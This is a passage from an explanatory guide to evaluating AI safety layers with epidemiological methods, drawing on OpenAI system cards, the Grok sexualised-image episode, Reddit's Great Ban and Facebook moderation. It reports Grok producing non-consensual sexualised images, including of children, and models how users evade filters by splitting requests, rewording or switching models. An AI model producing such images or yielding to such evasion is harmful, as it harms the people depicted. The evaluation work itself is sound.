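| Emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4% (down 95%) | 31.2% to 1.4% (down 96%) |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% to 6.7% (down 47%) | 10.7% to 10.7% (no change) |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% to 11.0% (down 44%) | 14.2% to 5.7% (down 60%) |

The relative reduction for emotional reliance hardly changed, but the absolute reduction fell from 47 points to 30. The improvement on self-harm intent disappeared. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. The differences could come from new prompts, new graders or ordinary variation.

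Later system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, have the same problem. On requests for help with nonviolent crimes, GPT-5.1 Instant failed 14.7% of the time in the November 2025 card, 34.4% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) and 9.3% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026). GPT-5.5 Instant failed 4.3% of the time in the May card. Compared with the older model's score in the March card, that is an 87.5% reduction in failures, but within the May card the reduction is 54%. OpenAI rescores its older models for each card, so readers can avoid this error by comparing models only within one card. The May card also compares GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor using a paired McNemar test. OpenAI ran the card's content tests without system-level safeguards, so adding or removing a safety layer would not change those scores.

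The estimates from live conversations are more relevant to users, but they measure the combined effect of several changes. Alongside the new model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the 65% reduction for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The rerouting may also have changed which conversations the new model received.

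OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledged that small differences in measurement could have a large effect on the results. At that prevalence, even an accurate detector may flag more harmless messages than real emergencies, so a change in the detector could matter as much as in the earlier example. OpenAI doesn't report changing the detector between the two measurements, but it warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

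The clinicians' ratings cover a different change, from GPT-4o to the October version of GPT-5, so the gap between 39% and 89% doesn't mean the automated graders were too generous. Disagreement between the clinicians probably also lowered their figures. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses, about what we would expect if each misjudged 15% of responses at random. At that error rate, a true fall in bad responses from 40% to 8% would appear as a fall from 43% to about 21%, so an 80% reduction would look like a 52% reduction.

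For its next model, OpenAI used a better design, the A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. It reported early results in November 2025. GPT-5.1 Instant failed the offline test for mental health more often than the October model did (11.7% against 5.6%), but the live measurements suggested a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence. In March 2026, an offline test showed a decline on self-harm that OpenAI didn't see in its live experiment. The offline tests concentrate on conversations close to the worst case, so the offline and live results may both be correct for the conversations they cover.

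### The safety-summary test of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI described an addition to ChatGPT that is more like a safety layer. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about warning signs in a person's earlier conversations, and ChatGPT can use them when a serious risk arises later. An evaluator could measure the summaries' effect by running the same ChatGPT model with and without them.

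OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports these improvements in safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others | Did the model stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% | No, OpenAI had changed its policies and training |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% | Unclear |

OpenAI names only one model for the second test, GPT-5.5 Instant, so it may have compared that model with and without summaries. But OpenAI doesn't describe the comparison, and it also trained ChatGPT to use the added context more carefully, so the earlier score could come from a differently trained version. The only comparison OpenAI explicitly describes as with or without summaries measured which responses users preferred in everyday chats. Users showed no meaningful preference, which is evidence that the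 summaries don't make ordinary answers worse. The published results don't establish how much harm the summaries prevent.

OpenAI also gives no starting rates or sample sizes for the safety tests. If the 50% is a relative increase, safe responses might have risen from 20% to 30%, which would cut unsafe ones by an eighth, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters.

### Grok's image restrictions

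Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Its public account on X edits photos when users ask and posts the results. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images the account posted.

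| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22–30 December | The account posts 311,762 images |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
| 31 December–8 January | The account posts more than 4.4 million images |
| 8–9 January | X limits the account's image generation to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 14 January | X announces that the account will no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users |

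The number of images the account posted rose 14-fold between two nine-day periods, apparently because of publicity and not because X had removed a safeguard. If public interest had faded just as quickly, the number would have fallen by 93% without any restrictions. An operator who used the surge as the baseline could therefore claim nearly any safeguard as a success. The counts also include harmless images, so they don't show how much sexualised material the account posted before the surge.

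Estimates of the share of images that were sexualised depended on the definition. Conger and colleagues put it at at least 41%, counting only images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put it at 65%, counting men and children as well. Using 65% as the "before" figure and 41% as the "after" figure would show a 37% reduction even if only the method had changed.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, came closest to measuring the effect of the restrictions. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the images sampled from the public account from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, compared with fewer than 10% on 13–14 January. The drop is large, and most of the baseline period came before the surge, so something clearly changed on the account.

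It is hard to tell what caused the drop, because much of it seems to have come before 14 January, when X announced its ban on revealing edits. X may have quietly switched on some safeguards earlier, or the paywall may have been responsible. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* reports that verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If 10% of verified users' images and 61% of other users' images had shown minimal attire, the overall share of such images before the paywall would have been about 50%. Removing the other users would then have reduced it to 10% without any filter. AI Forensics could check this by calculating the earlier share for verified users alone. Government investigations and the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia came in the same few days and may also have affected what people requested.

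The January restrictions on X left other ways to generate images with Grok. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still generated images without a subscription. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found that the Grok website didn't require a login. Within 15 minutes on 9 January, CIR's analysts also found two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children. CIR had collected its data on abusive requests by searching for keywords, and a count made that way would fall if X blocked the usual phrases, even if people switched to new ones.

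Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test of the chatbot by nine reporters. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

| Test dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
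|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Grok's chatbot still made such images after X had restricted Grok's public account. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts, so refusing them was technically possible. But the reporters hadn't tested Grok before the restrictions, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had improved since December.

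The fall from 82% to 67% isn't good evidence of improvement either. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly −3 to 32 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The second batch of prompts may also have been easier or harder than the first. Reuters had asked the companies for comment five days before the second batch, which gave them an opportunity to make changes. The companies didn't answer when asked whether they had made any.

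These tests show that people could have moved from the public account to the chatbot, app or website, but they didn't measure how many did. AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Without a similar sample from December, we can't tell whether this was the channel's normal use or whether users had moved there. Private images may also do less damage than ones posted publicly under the victim's own photo, so even complete displacement wouldn't necessarily cancel the benefit.

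The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the investigation as still undecided on 3 December. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Any comparison of Grok's output before and after that week will have to separate the effect of the law from the effect of any changes xAI makes at the same time.

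### When a before-and-after comparison is enough

Some effects are so large and fast that a control arm would add little. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If the bead had been there for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 ten-second periods. If we count half a removal in that time, to avoid dividing by zero, the treatment made removal 1,440 times as likely in any ten-second period. People tend to report successes more than failures, so Glasziou and colleagues looked for a series of cases and found one in which the method had worked for 15 of 19 children.

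Glasziou and colleagues suggest trusting a before-and-after comparison only when the probability that chance explains the difference is below 1% and one rate is more than ten times the other. Confounding can easily double or halve a rate, but it would have to be implausibly strong to change one by a factor of ten. The two misleading treatment claims they cite, for hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, both involved ratios of only about 2. They describe the threshold as a matter of judgement. The comparison is also more convincing when the condition is stable, because it is easier to predict what would have happened without treatment.

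Most of the figures above don't reach that threshold:

| Comparison | Rate before divided by rate after |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, production traffic, 65% reduction | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, production traffic, about 80% reduction | about 5 |
| Grok's public account, minimal attire | more than 5 |
| Invented filter, 400 to 60 harmful answers a week | 6.7 |
| OpenAI, automated test, emotional reliance | about 17 |

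The automated test for emotional reliance satisfies the rule, but the rule assumes that the cases weren't chosen because the old system handled them badly. A biased test set or a new grader can produce a ratio of 17 much more easily than ordinary confounding can.

A filter on the invented service would pass if harmful answers had stayed between 40 and 75 a day for months, dropped to about 3 on launch day and stayed there. The operator would still need to use the same grader throughout, check that nothing else changed that day and check whether harmful answers rose in its other products. The actual filter, with a ratio of 6.7, is a borderline case. A sharp drop on launch day after a long, flat series would be fairly convincing evidence that it works, but the operator shouldn't treat the 85% reduction as exact. For smaller effects or less stable series, the operator needs a control group or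 a method such as interrupted time series, which estimates how the earlier trend would have continued.

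## Adjusting for confounding when nothing was randomised

An operator that never randomised a layer may still be able to compare customers who use it with customers who don't. The comparison will be wrong if the two groups already differed in how likely they were to cause harm. Several methods can correct for such differences, but each relies on an assumption that the operator can only partly check.

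### One layer, two opposite results

Suppose a company serves 10,000 high-risk and 10,000 low-risk business accounts. Without a layer, 40 of every 1,000 high-risk accounts and 4 of every 1,000 low-risk accounts cause a harmful incident each year. The layer halves both rates. If 90% of the low-risk accounts and 10% of the high-risk ones use it, a year's incidents look like this:

| | With the layer | Without the layer | Reduction |
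|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 18 of 9,000 accounts | 4 of 1,000 | 50% |
| High-risk | 20 of 1,000 | 360 of 9,000 | 50% |
| All | 38 of 10,000 | 364 of 10,000 | 90% |

The overall reduction of 90% is far too high, because most accounts with the layer are low-risk ones that would have caused few incidents anyway. If 10% of the low-risk accounts and 90% of the high-risk ones use it instead, the same layer appears to more than double harm:

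| | With the layer | Without the layer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 2 of 1,000 accounts | 36 of 9,000 | 50% |
| High-risk | 180 of 9,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 50% |
| All | 182 of 10,000 | 76 of 10,000 | −139% |

Stratifying, which means comparing accounts only within their own risk group, gives the correct answer of 50% in both cases.

In medical research, healthy-user bias occurs because people who take preventive medicines often look after their health in other ways too, which makes the medicines look more effective than they are. The same bias would inflate a safety layer's measured benefit if the companies that chose the layer were also the ones with careful compliance departments. Confounding by indication occurs when doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, who then do worse than people who didn't need it. An operator creates the same problem by imposing a layer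 on accounts that have already caused trouble.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known medical case is hormone therapy after menopause. Many observational studies in the 1980s and 1990s found less heart disease among women who took hormones. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which users of combined oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of non-users. But in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which randomised over 16,000 women to this combination or a placebo, reported a rate of heart disease 1.29 times as high with the hormones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

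Healthy-user bias is probably only part of the explanation. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) compared the trial with an observational study of 53,054 women run by the same initiative. With adjustment for age alone, the hazard ratios (ratios of event rates over time) for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39% to 48% lower in the observational study. But the hazard ratios also tended to fall the longer women had been taking hormones, and the observational data came mostly from long-term users. After adjustment for confounding and time since starting hormones, the two studies' results were similar, although some difference remained for stroke.

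In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the studies that had suggested a benefit, as a series of trials. Each trial compared women who had just started hormones with eligible women who hadn't. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up. They concluded that differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could largely explain why the two studies' results differed.

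Suissa instead blames errors in how researchers counted time. For example, a Canadian study of lung disease followed patients after they left hospital and counted them as users of inhaled steroids if they filled a prescription within 90 days. Users died at a 29% lower rate than non-users. But by definition, no user could die before filling the prescription, a problem epidemiologists call immortal time bias. When Suissa moved this waiting time from the users to the non-users in a simplified version of the data, the ratio of death rates rose from 0.71 to 1.0, meaning no benefit.

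An operator would make the same mistake by counting an account as guarded if its owner switched on the layer at any time in the first 90 days. Nearly all accounts banned for abuse in the first week would count as unguarded, because their owners had little chance to switch it on.

These different problems have the same remedy, which epidemiologists call a new-user design. For a safety layer, the evaluator would start follow-up on the day an account switches the layer on, and compare it with similar accounts that could have done so that day but didn't. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a Swedish study with this kind of design, found hazard ratios of 0.93 to 1.13 for the main oral therapies, none clearly different from 1, compared with 0.66 in the older studies.

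The disagreement over hormone therapy was unusually large, but smaller ones are common. According to *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study*, reviews generally find good agreement between observational studies and trials, yet in one comparison 62% of results on the same topic had odds ratios that differed by more than 50%. An operator should therefore trust the direction of an adjusted estimate more than its exact size.

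### Standardisation and inverse probability weighting

Standardisation combines the results for separate groups into one figure. The evaluator uses each group's rates to estimate the incident rate for the whole population, first as if every account had the layer and then as if none did. In both tables above, the estimates are 11 incidents per 1,000 accounts with the layer (the average of 20 and 2) and 22 without it (the average of 40 and 4), a reduction of 50%.

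Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* (Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to weight each subject by 1 divided by the probability, given the measured confounders, of receiving the exposure that the subject actually received. In the first table, a low-risk account had a 90% chance of having the layer, so each one that has it gets a weight of 1.11. A high-risk account had a 10% chance, so each one that has it gets a weight of 10. The 38 incidents become 18 × 1.11 + 20 × 10 = 220 in a weighted group of 20,000 accounts, or 11 per 1,000. With many confounders, the groups would be too small to compare one by one, so the evaluator uses a statistical model to predict each account's chance of having the layer.

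Talbot and colleagues use these weights to calculate attributable fractions, and an operator could use them for the preventable fraction. In the first table, the current rate is 20.1 incidents per 1,000 accounts, and full coverage would reduce it to 11, so the preventable fraction is 45%. Only the guarded accounts need weights in this calculation, because the current rate is already known.

Both methods assume that the evaluator has measured every important confounder accurately. If the operator's risk labels were right for only 80% of accounts in each group, stratifying the first table by those labels and standardising would give a reduction of 85%, barely more accurate than the unadjusted 90%. The evaluator can check that the weighted groups have similar industries, ages and past violations, but this won't reveal a difference in something nobody recorded.

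A second assumption, called positivity, is that every kind of account has some chance of being in either group. If only 10 of the 10,000 high-risk accounts had the layer, each would get a weight of 1,000. A single incident among them would add 50 per 1,000 to the estimated rate with the layer, making the layer appear to increase harm. Very large weights are a warning sign, and the evaluator may have to limit the conclusion to kinds of account that are reasonably common in both groups.

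Logs from AI agents can violate positivity completely. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied proposed safety gates that would refuse a risky action and let the agent try something else. The existing system ran every action, so its logs contained no examples of what the agent did after a refusal. From a log of 7,200 episodes, they could not decide whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then restored saved copies of the agent's environment and reran only the episodes that each gate would have interrupted. They reached the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

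Talbot and colleagues also list assumptions that are easy to overlook. Guarding one account must not affect incidents on another, and accounts that leave early must not differ in risk from those that stay. If the operator quickly bans the most abusive unguarded accounts, their later incidents never happen, and the layer will seem less useful than it is.

### Difference-in-differences and Reddit's Great Ban

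In the first Nextdoor trial, difference-in-differences corrected for a chance difference between randomised groups. Without randomisation, it corrects for any difference between the groups that stays constant over time, even an unmeasured one. This assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the layer.

Trends can be parallel in absolute terms but not in relative terms, or the reverse. Suppose incidents fall from 20 to 8 per 1,000 in the group that gets a layer and from 10 to 8 in the group that doesn't. If the first group's rate would also have fallen by 2 per 1,000 without the layer, it would have reached 18, and the layer's relative reduction is 56%. If it would have fallen by 20%, as the second group's did, it would have reached 16, and the reduction is 50%. An evaluator can check which assumption fits the months before the launch, although parallel trends before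 a launch don't guarantee parallel trends after it.

*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Great Ban of June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums over hate speech and toxicity. The study followed 16,540 regular users of 15 popular banned forums for seven months before and after the ban, looking only at what they wrote elsewhere on Reddit. The comparison group was 16,937 users of r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics, which discussed similar topics. A classifier rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 1.

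The clearest effect of the ban was that 15.6% of the banned forums' users stopped commenting on Reddit, compared with about 2% of the comparison group. The users who left had been more toxic than those who stayed (0.167 against 0.147). They may have moved their toxic comments to other sites, so less toxicity on Reddit doesn't necessarily mean less harm overall.

Among users who stayed, average toxicity changed very little:

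| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned forums' users | 0.147 | 0.141 | −0.006 |
| Comparison group | 0.120 | 0.119 | −0.001 |

Cima and colleagues report a reduction of 4.1%, which appears to be the first group's fall before subtracting the comparison group's change. Subtracting it leaves a reduction of 0.005, or 3.4%, although rounding makes such small differences imprecise. Some results for single forums are harder to reconcile. Users of r/The_Donald averaged 0.145 both before and after the ban, but the paper's regression gives a reduction of 0.005, perhaps because it weighted users or comments differently. The fall in toxicity is therefore much less certain than the departures.

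Keeping the same people in both periods matters. If Cima and colleagues had compared everyone before the ban with those who remained afterwards, average toxicity would have fallen from 0.150 to 0.141, and about a third of that fall would have come from toxic users leaving.

Some users also reacted strongly, which the average doesn't show. Among those who stayed, about 5% had their toxicity rise by more than 0.1, which is roughly 70% of the average level before the ban. Some of these changes are probably noise, especially for people who wrote few comments, but the pattern persisted when Cima and colleagues looked only at consistently active users. Very large changes in either direction were also much rarer in the comparison group.

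Monthly toxicity in the two groups followed parallel trends before the ban. But the George Floyd protests and the pandemic dominated much of 2020, and users of r/The_Donald may have reacted to them differently from users of r/AskReddit. Cima and colleagues also assume that the ban didn't affect the comparison group, because nobody belonged to both groups. This seems optimistic, since people from the banned forums could still argue with people in r/politics. If those arguments made the comparison group more toxic, the ban would look more effective than it was.

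### Interrupted time series

When everyone gets a layer at once, an interrupted time series fits a line to the weeks before the launch, extends it, and compares it with what happened:

harm rate in week *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × (*t* − launch week)

*D* is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The earlier trend is *b*, the sudden change at launch is *c*, and the later change in slope is *d*. For the useless filter launched while harmful answers were already falling by 5% a week, this model would correctly estimate both *c* and *d* at zero if the evaluator fitted it to the logarithm of the rate. The logarithm is needed because the rate falls by a constant percentage, not a constant amount.

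The method assumes that the trend would have continued without the layer and that nothing else changed at the same time. The evaluator can check this by repeating the analysis with false launch dates, or with a second series that the layer shouldn't affect. Neighbouring weeks tend to be alike, and the confidence intervals should allow for this, since treating the weeks as independent makes an estimate look too precise.

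Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier would suit this design. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic could grade a random sample of biology answers every week and test whether harmful ones became more common after the change. Harmful cybersecurity answers could serve as the second series, because the update concerned biology. A gradual rise would be harder to interpret than a sudden one, because it might mean that attackers were finding gaps in the new classifier, or just that biologists who had given up on Fable 5 were returning and asking more questions.

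### Regression discontinuity at a classifier's threshold

Many filters block requests that a classifier scores above a fixed threshold. Requests just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike apart from the block. A regression discontinuity design compares these two groups, which is almost as good as randomising borderline requests and doesn't require the operator to change anything.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the design to 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone using the default settings. If a comment scored above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the commenter.

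Some comments below a threshold still got deleted, for instance after user reports, and some above it survived. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design:

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold / jump in the share of comments deleted

For example, if crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowers later violations by 0.06 per user, each deletion prevents 0.12 violations. The real results for deletion were as follows, with violations meaning later comments that Facebook hid or deleted:

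| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offender's violations, next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offender's comments, next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Later violations in a short thread | 1.5 | −0.9 (−1.6 to −0.3) |
| Later comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |

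Deletion roughly halved first-time offenders' violations in the following week. Part of this came from people commenting less, but after 28 days they were commenting about as much as before and still breaking the rules less. Threads with up to 20 earlier comments also had fewer violations by other people, but deletion had no clear effect in longer threads.

Hiding comments didn't measurably change behaviour. For first-time offenders, the confidence interval for violations over seven days ran from −0.011 to 0.026, so any reduction was at most a tenth as large as the one from deletion. In the Nextdoor trials, hiding posts without telling their writers also had little effect on behaviour. Hiding may still have protected readers, but the study didn't measure that.

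Several features of the study limit what it shows about deletion. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually already hidden, so the figures compare deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing. The figures also combine the effect of deletion with that of the warning. And because Facebook's systems identified the violations, someone who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped making them.

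The design assumes that people can't control which side of the threshold they land on. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked for unusual numbers of comments on either side and found none. On a chat service, this assumption is much more doubtful, because an attacker can reword a blocked request until it just passes. An unusually large number of requests right below the threshold would suggest this. Using only each user's first request near the threshold, as the Facebook study did with comments, would reduce the problem. Even then, the result would apply only to borderline requests, not to the blatant ones that account for most of a filter's blocks.

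### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome is one that the layer can't affect but that would differ between the groups if they weren't comparable. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used comments and violations from before each intervention as negative controls. None of the 48 comparisons showed a significant difference, which is good evidence that the comments on either side of each threshold were alike.

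Suppose the layer at the company with 20,000 accounts covers only text, but the accounts can also generate images. Each year, 10 in 1,000 high-risk accounts and 1 in 1,000 low-risk accounts create abusive images. With the mix of accounts in the first table, the rate would be 1.9 per 1,000 among accounts with the layer, 79% lower than the 9.1 per 1,000 among those without it. The layer can't have caused this difference, so the evaluator should suspect that most of the 90% reduction in text incidents also comes from differences between the accounts.

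An evaluator can sometimes correct for the bias as well as detect it. The ratio of text incidents with the layer to those without it is 3.8/36.4, or 0.104, and the same ratio for images is 1.9/9.1, or 0.209. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, the true effect. The result is exact because high-risk accounts are ten times as likely as low-risk ones to cause either kind of harm, which an evaluator would rarely know in practice. The correction would fail if users who couldn't get harmful text turned to images instead.

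### The E-value

The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result completely. If RR is the risk ratio, turned upside down where necessary so that it is above 1, then:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

To fully explain the result, a confounder would need a risk ratio at least as large as the E-value with both the use of the layer and the harm. For the older hormone studies, inverting the ratio of 0.66 gives 1.52 and an E-value of 2.4, so a moderately strong confounder would have been enough. The E-value does not account for errors in counting time or measuring outcomes, which may have mattered just as much in those studies.

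A high E-value can also be falsely reassuring. In the first table, RR is 36.4/3.8, or 9.6, and the E-value is 18.6. The actual confounder, the account's risk level, is weaker than that, since high-risk accounts are 9 times as common in the group without the layer and 10 times as likely to cause harm. It can't explain the whole effect, but it inflates the estimated effect from 50% to 90%. It is more useful to calculate the largest factor by which a confounder of a given strength could inflate RR, which is the product of its two ratios divided by one less than their sum. Here that is 90/18, or 5. Dividing 9.6 by 5 leaves a ratio of 1.9, close to the true ratio of 2.

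### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products, released that November, that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Comparing the two products' misuse rates would not isolate the effect of Fable's safeguards, because the products also have different users.

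The users differ too much for this to work. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 40% of harmful attempts without the extra safeguards, and the safeguards reduce this to 4%.

| | Harmful attempts per million requests | Attempts that succeed | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, open to everyone | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Mythos, verified organisations | 20 | 40% | 8 |

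Fable's misuse rate is five times as high as Mythos's, even though Fable's safeguards prevent 90% of harmful answers. An analyst who compared only the two rates could wrongly conclude that the safeguards cause harm. Counting requests that merely look dangerous could instead make the safeguards seem more effective than they are, because vaccine researchers and security testers make many such requests for legitimate reasons.

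Stratifying by type of user wouldn't solve this, because anonymous members of the public can't get Mythos. That leaves no comparison group of such users without the safeguards, so positivity fails. A negative control would at least reveal the problem. If Mythos users also attempted far less financial fraud, which biology and cybersecurity safeguards presumably don't affect, the gap in misuse would mostly reflect who the users are.

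Anthropic could get a better estimate with difference-in-differences, by comparing organisations that move from Fable to Mythos with similar ones still waiting for approval. But an organisation may apply because it is about to start more sensitive work, so its requests might have changed even without the move. The result would also apply only to organisations that can pass verification, which are probably not the ones the safeguards are mainly meant to stop. A paired offline test that sends identical harmful requests to both products would be far more informative about the effect on everyone else than comparing the products' users.

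## From blocked answers to harm in the world

Most of the estimates so far count harmful answers. Operators install safety layers to prevent what people might do with those answers, such as defraud somebody or build a weapon. A harmful answer is therefore a surrogate outcome, a measurable stand-in for the harm itself. A block is a weaker surrogate, because many blocked requests would not have produced a harmful answer anyway.

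Medical researchers often measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour response instead of survival, because this allows shorter, smaller trials. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use such a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They warn that these trials can mislead about a treatment's benefits and miss its harms.

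### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three of these drugs. Patients first tried the drugs, and the researchers randomised only the 1,727 of 2,309 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Judged by the surrogate, treatment had already worked for everyone in the trial. These patients then received either the drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months:

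| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

That is about one additional death for every 22 patients treated, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Lane and Tinker (2017) report in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* that the third drug did no better in a follow-on trial. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but one explanation Lane and Tinker mention for the deaths is that the drugs also slowed electrical signals in the heart, which made it easier for a signal to circulate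 and start a dangerous rhythm.

A surrogate can fully replace the final outcome only if the treatment affects that outcome solely through the surrogate. For a safety layer, let *S* be 1 if an attempt gets a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Z* be 1 if the layer is on and 0 if it is off. The condition is:

expected damage given *S* and *Z* = expected damage given *S* alone

This means, among other things, that a harmful answer that gets past the layer must do as much damage on average as one from the unguarded model. The filter on the invented chat service probably does not meet this condition. It cut harmful answers from 320 to 12 a week for crude attempts, but only from 80 to 48 for skilled ones. If a harmful answer leads to an average of $1,000 of damage after a crude attempt and $10,000 after a skilled one, weekly damage falls from $1,120,000 to $492,000, or 56%, while harmful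 answers fall by 85%. The average harmful answer does $2,800 of damage without the filter and $8,200 with it.

The correlation between harmful answers and damage would not reveal this problem. Weeks with more harmful answers would tend to have more damage with or without the filter, so an analyst could find a close relationship in both sets of data and still overestimate how much damage the filter prevents.

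### From an attempt to damage

An attempt at misuse does damage only if it produces a harmful answer, the answer improves the person's ability to do something harmful, the person acts, and the act succeeds.

Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a model for help with a crime. The unguarded model helps all of them, and each has a 10% chance of carrying out the crime, so we expect 1,000 crimes a year. Nobody succeeds without help. The developer then adds a layer that blocks 95% of the requests. In the table below, each row after the first changes one assumption.

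| What happens once the layer is on | Crimes a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks once, and those who are blocked give up | 50 | 95% |
| Blocked people have a 1% chance of succeeding without help | 145 | 85.5% |
| A fifth of blocked people split the request into harmless-looking parts and get the same help | 240 | 76% |
| Everyone asks up to ten times | 401 | 60% |
| Half of blocked people turn to another model, which gives them an 8% chance | 430 | 57% |
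| Half of the 10,000 expect a block or a ban and abandon the crime | 25 | 97.5% |

The layer blocks 95% of requests in each row, so a test with a fixed list of prompts would give the same result for every row.

The figure of 401 crimes for repeated attempts assumes that each try has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The true figure would probably be lower, because a filter that detects the topic will stop most rewordings of the same request. Account bans would also lower the figure, to 143 if the developer closed accounts after three blocked requests and nobody opened a new one.

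Substitution, or turning to another model, is harder for a developer to prevent or even notice. It also looks much like deterrence. In the last row, half of the people abandon the crime, leaving 25 crimes. If they went straight to the other model instead, there would be 425. The developer's logs would be identical in both cases, with half as many harmful requests as before.

A layer can deter only people who know about it, which may be why Nextdoor's silent filters had no measurable effect on how much offensive content people wrote. A threat to report users to the police might deter some people, but others might go elsewhere.

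An evaluator can include substitution in a test by giving people in every arm a complete task, letting them use any other tools, and judging the finished work instead of the model's answers. Human uplift trials come close to this design.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

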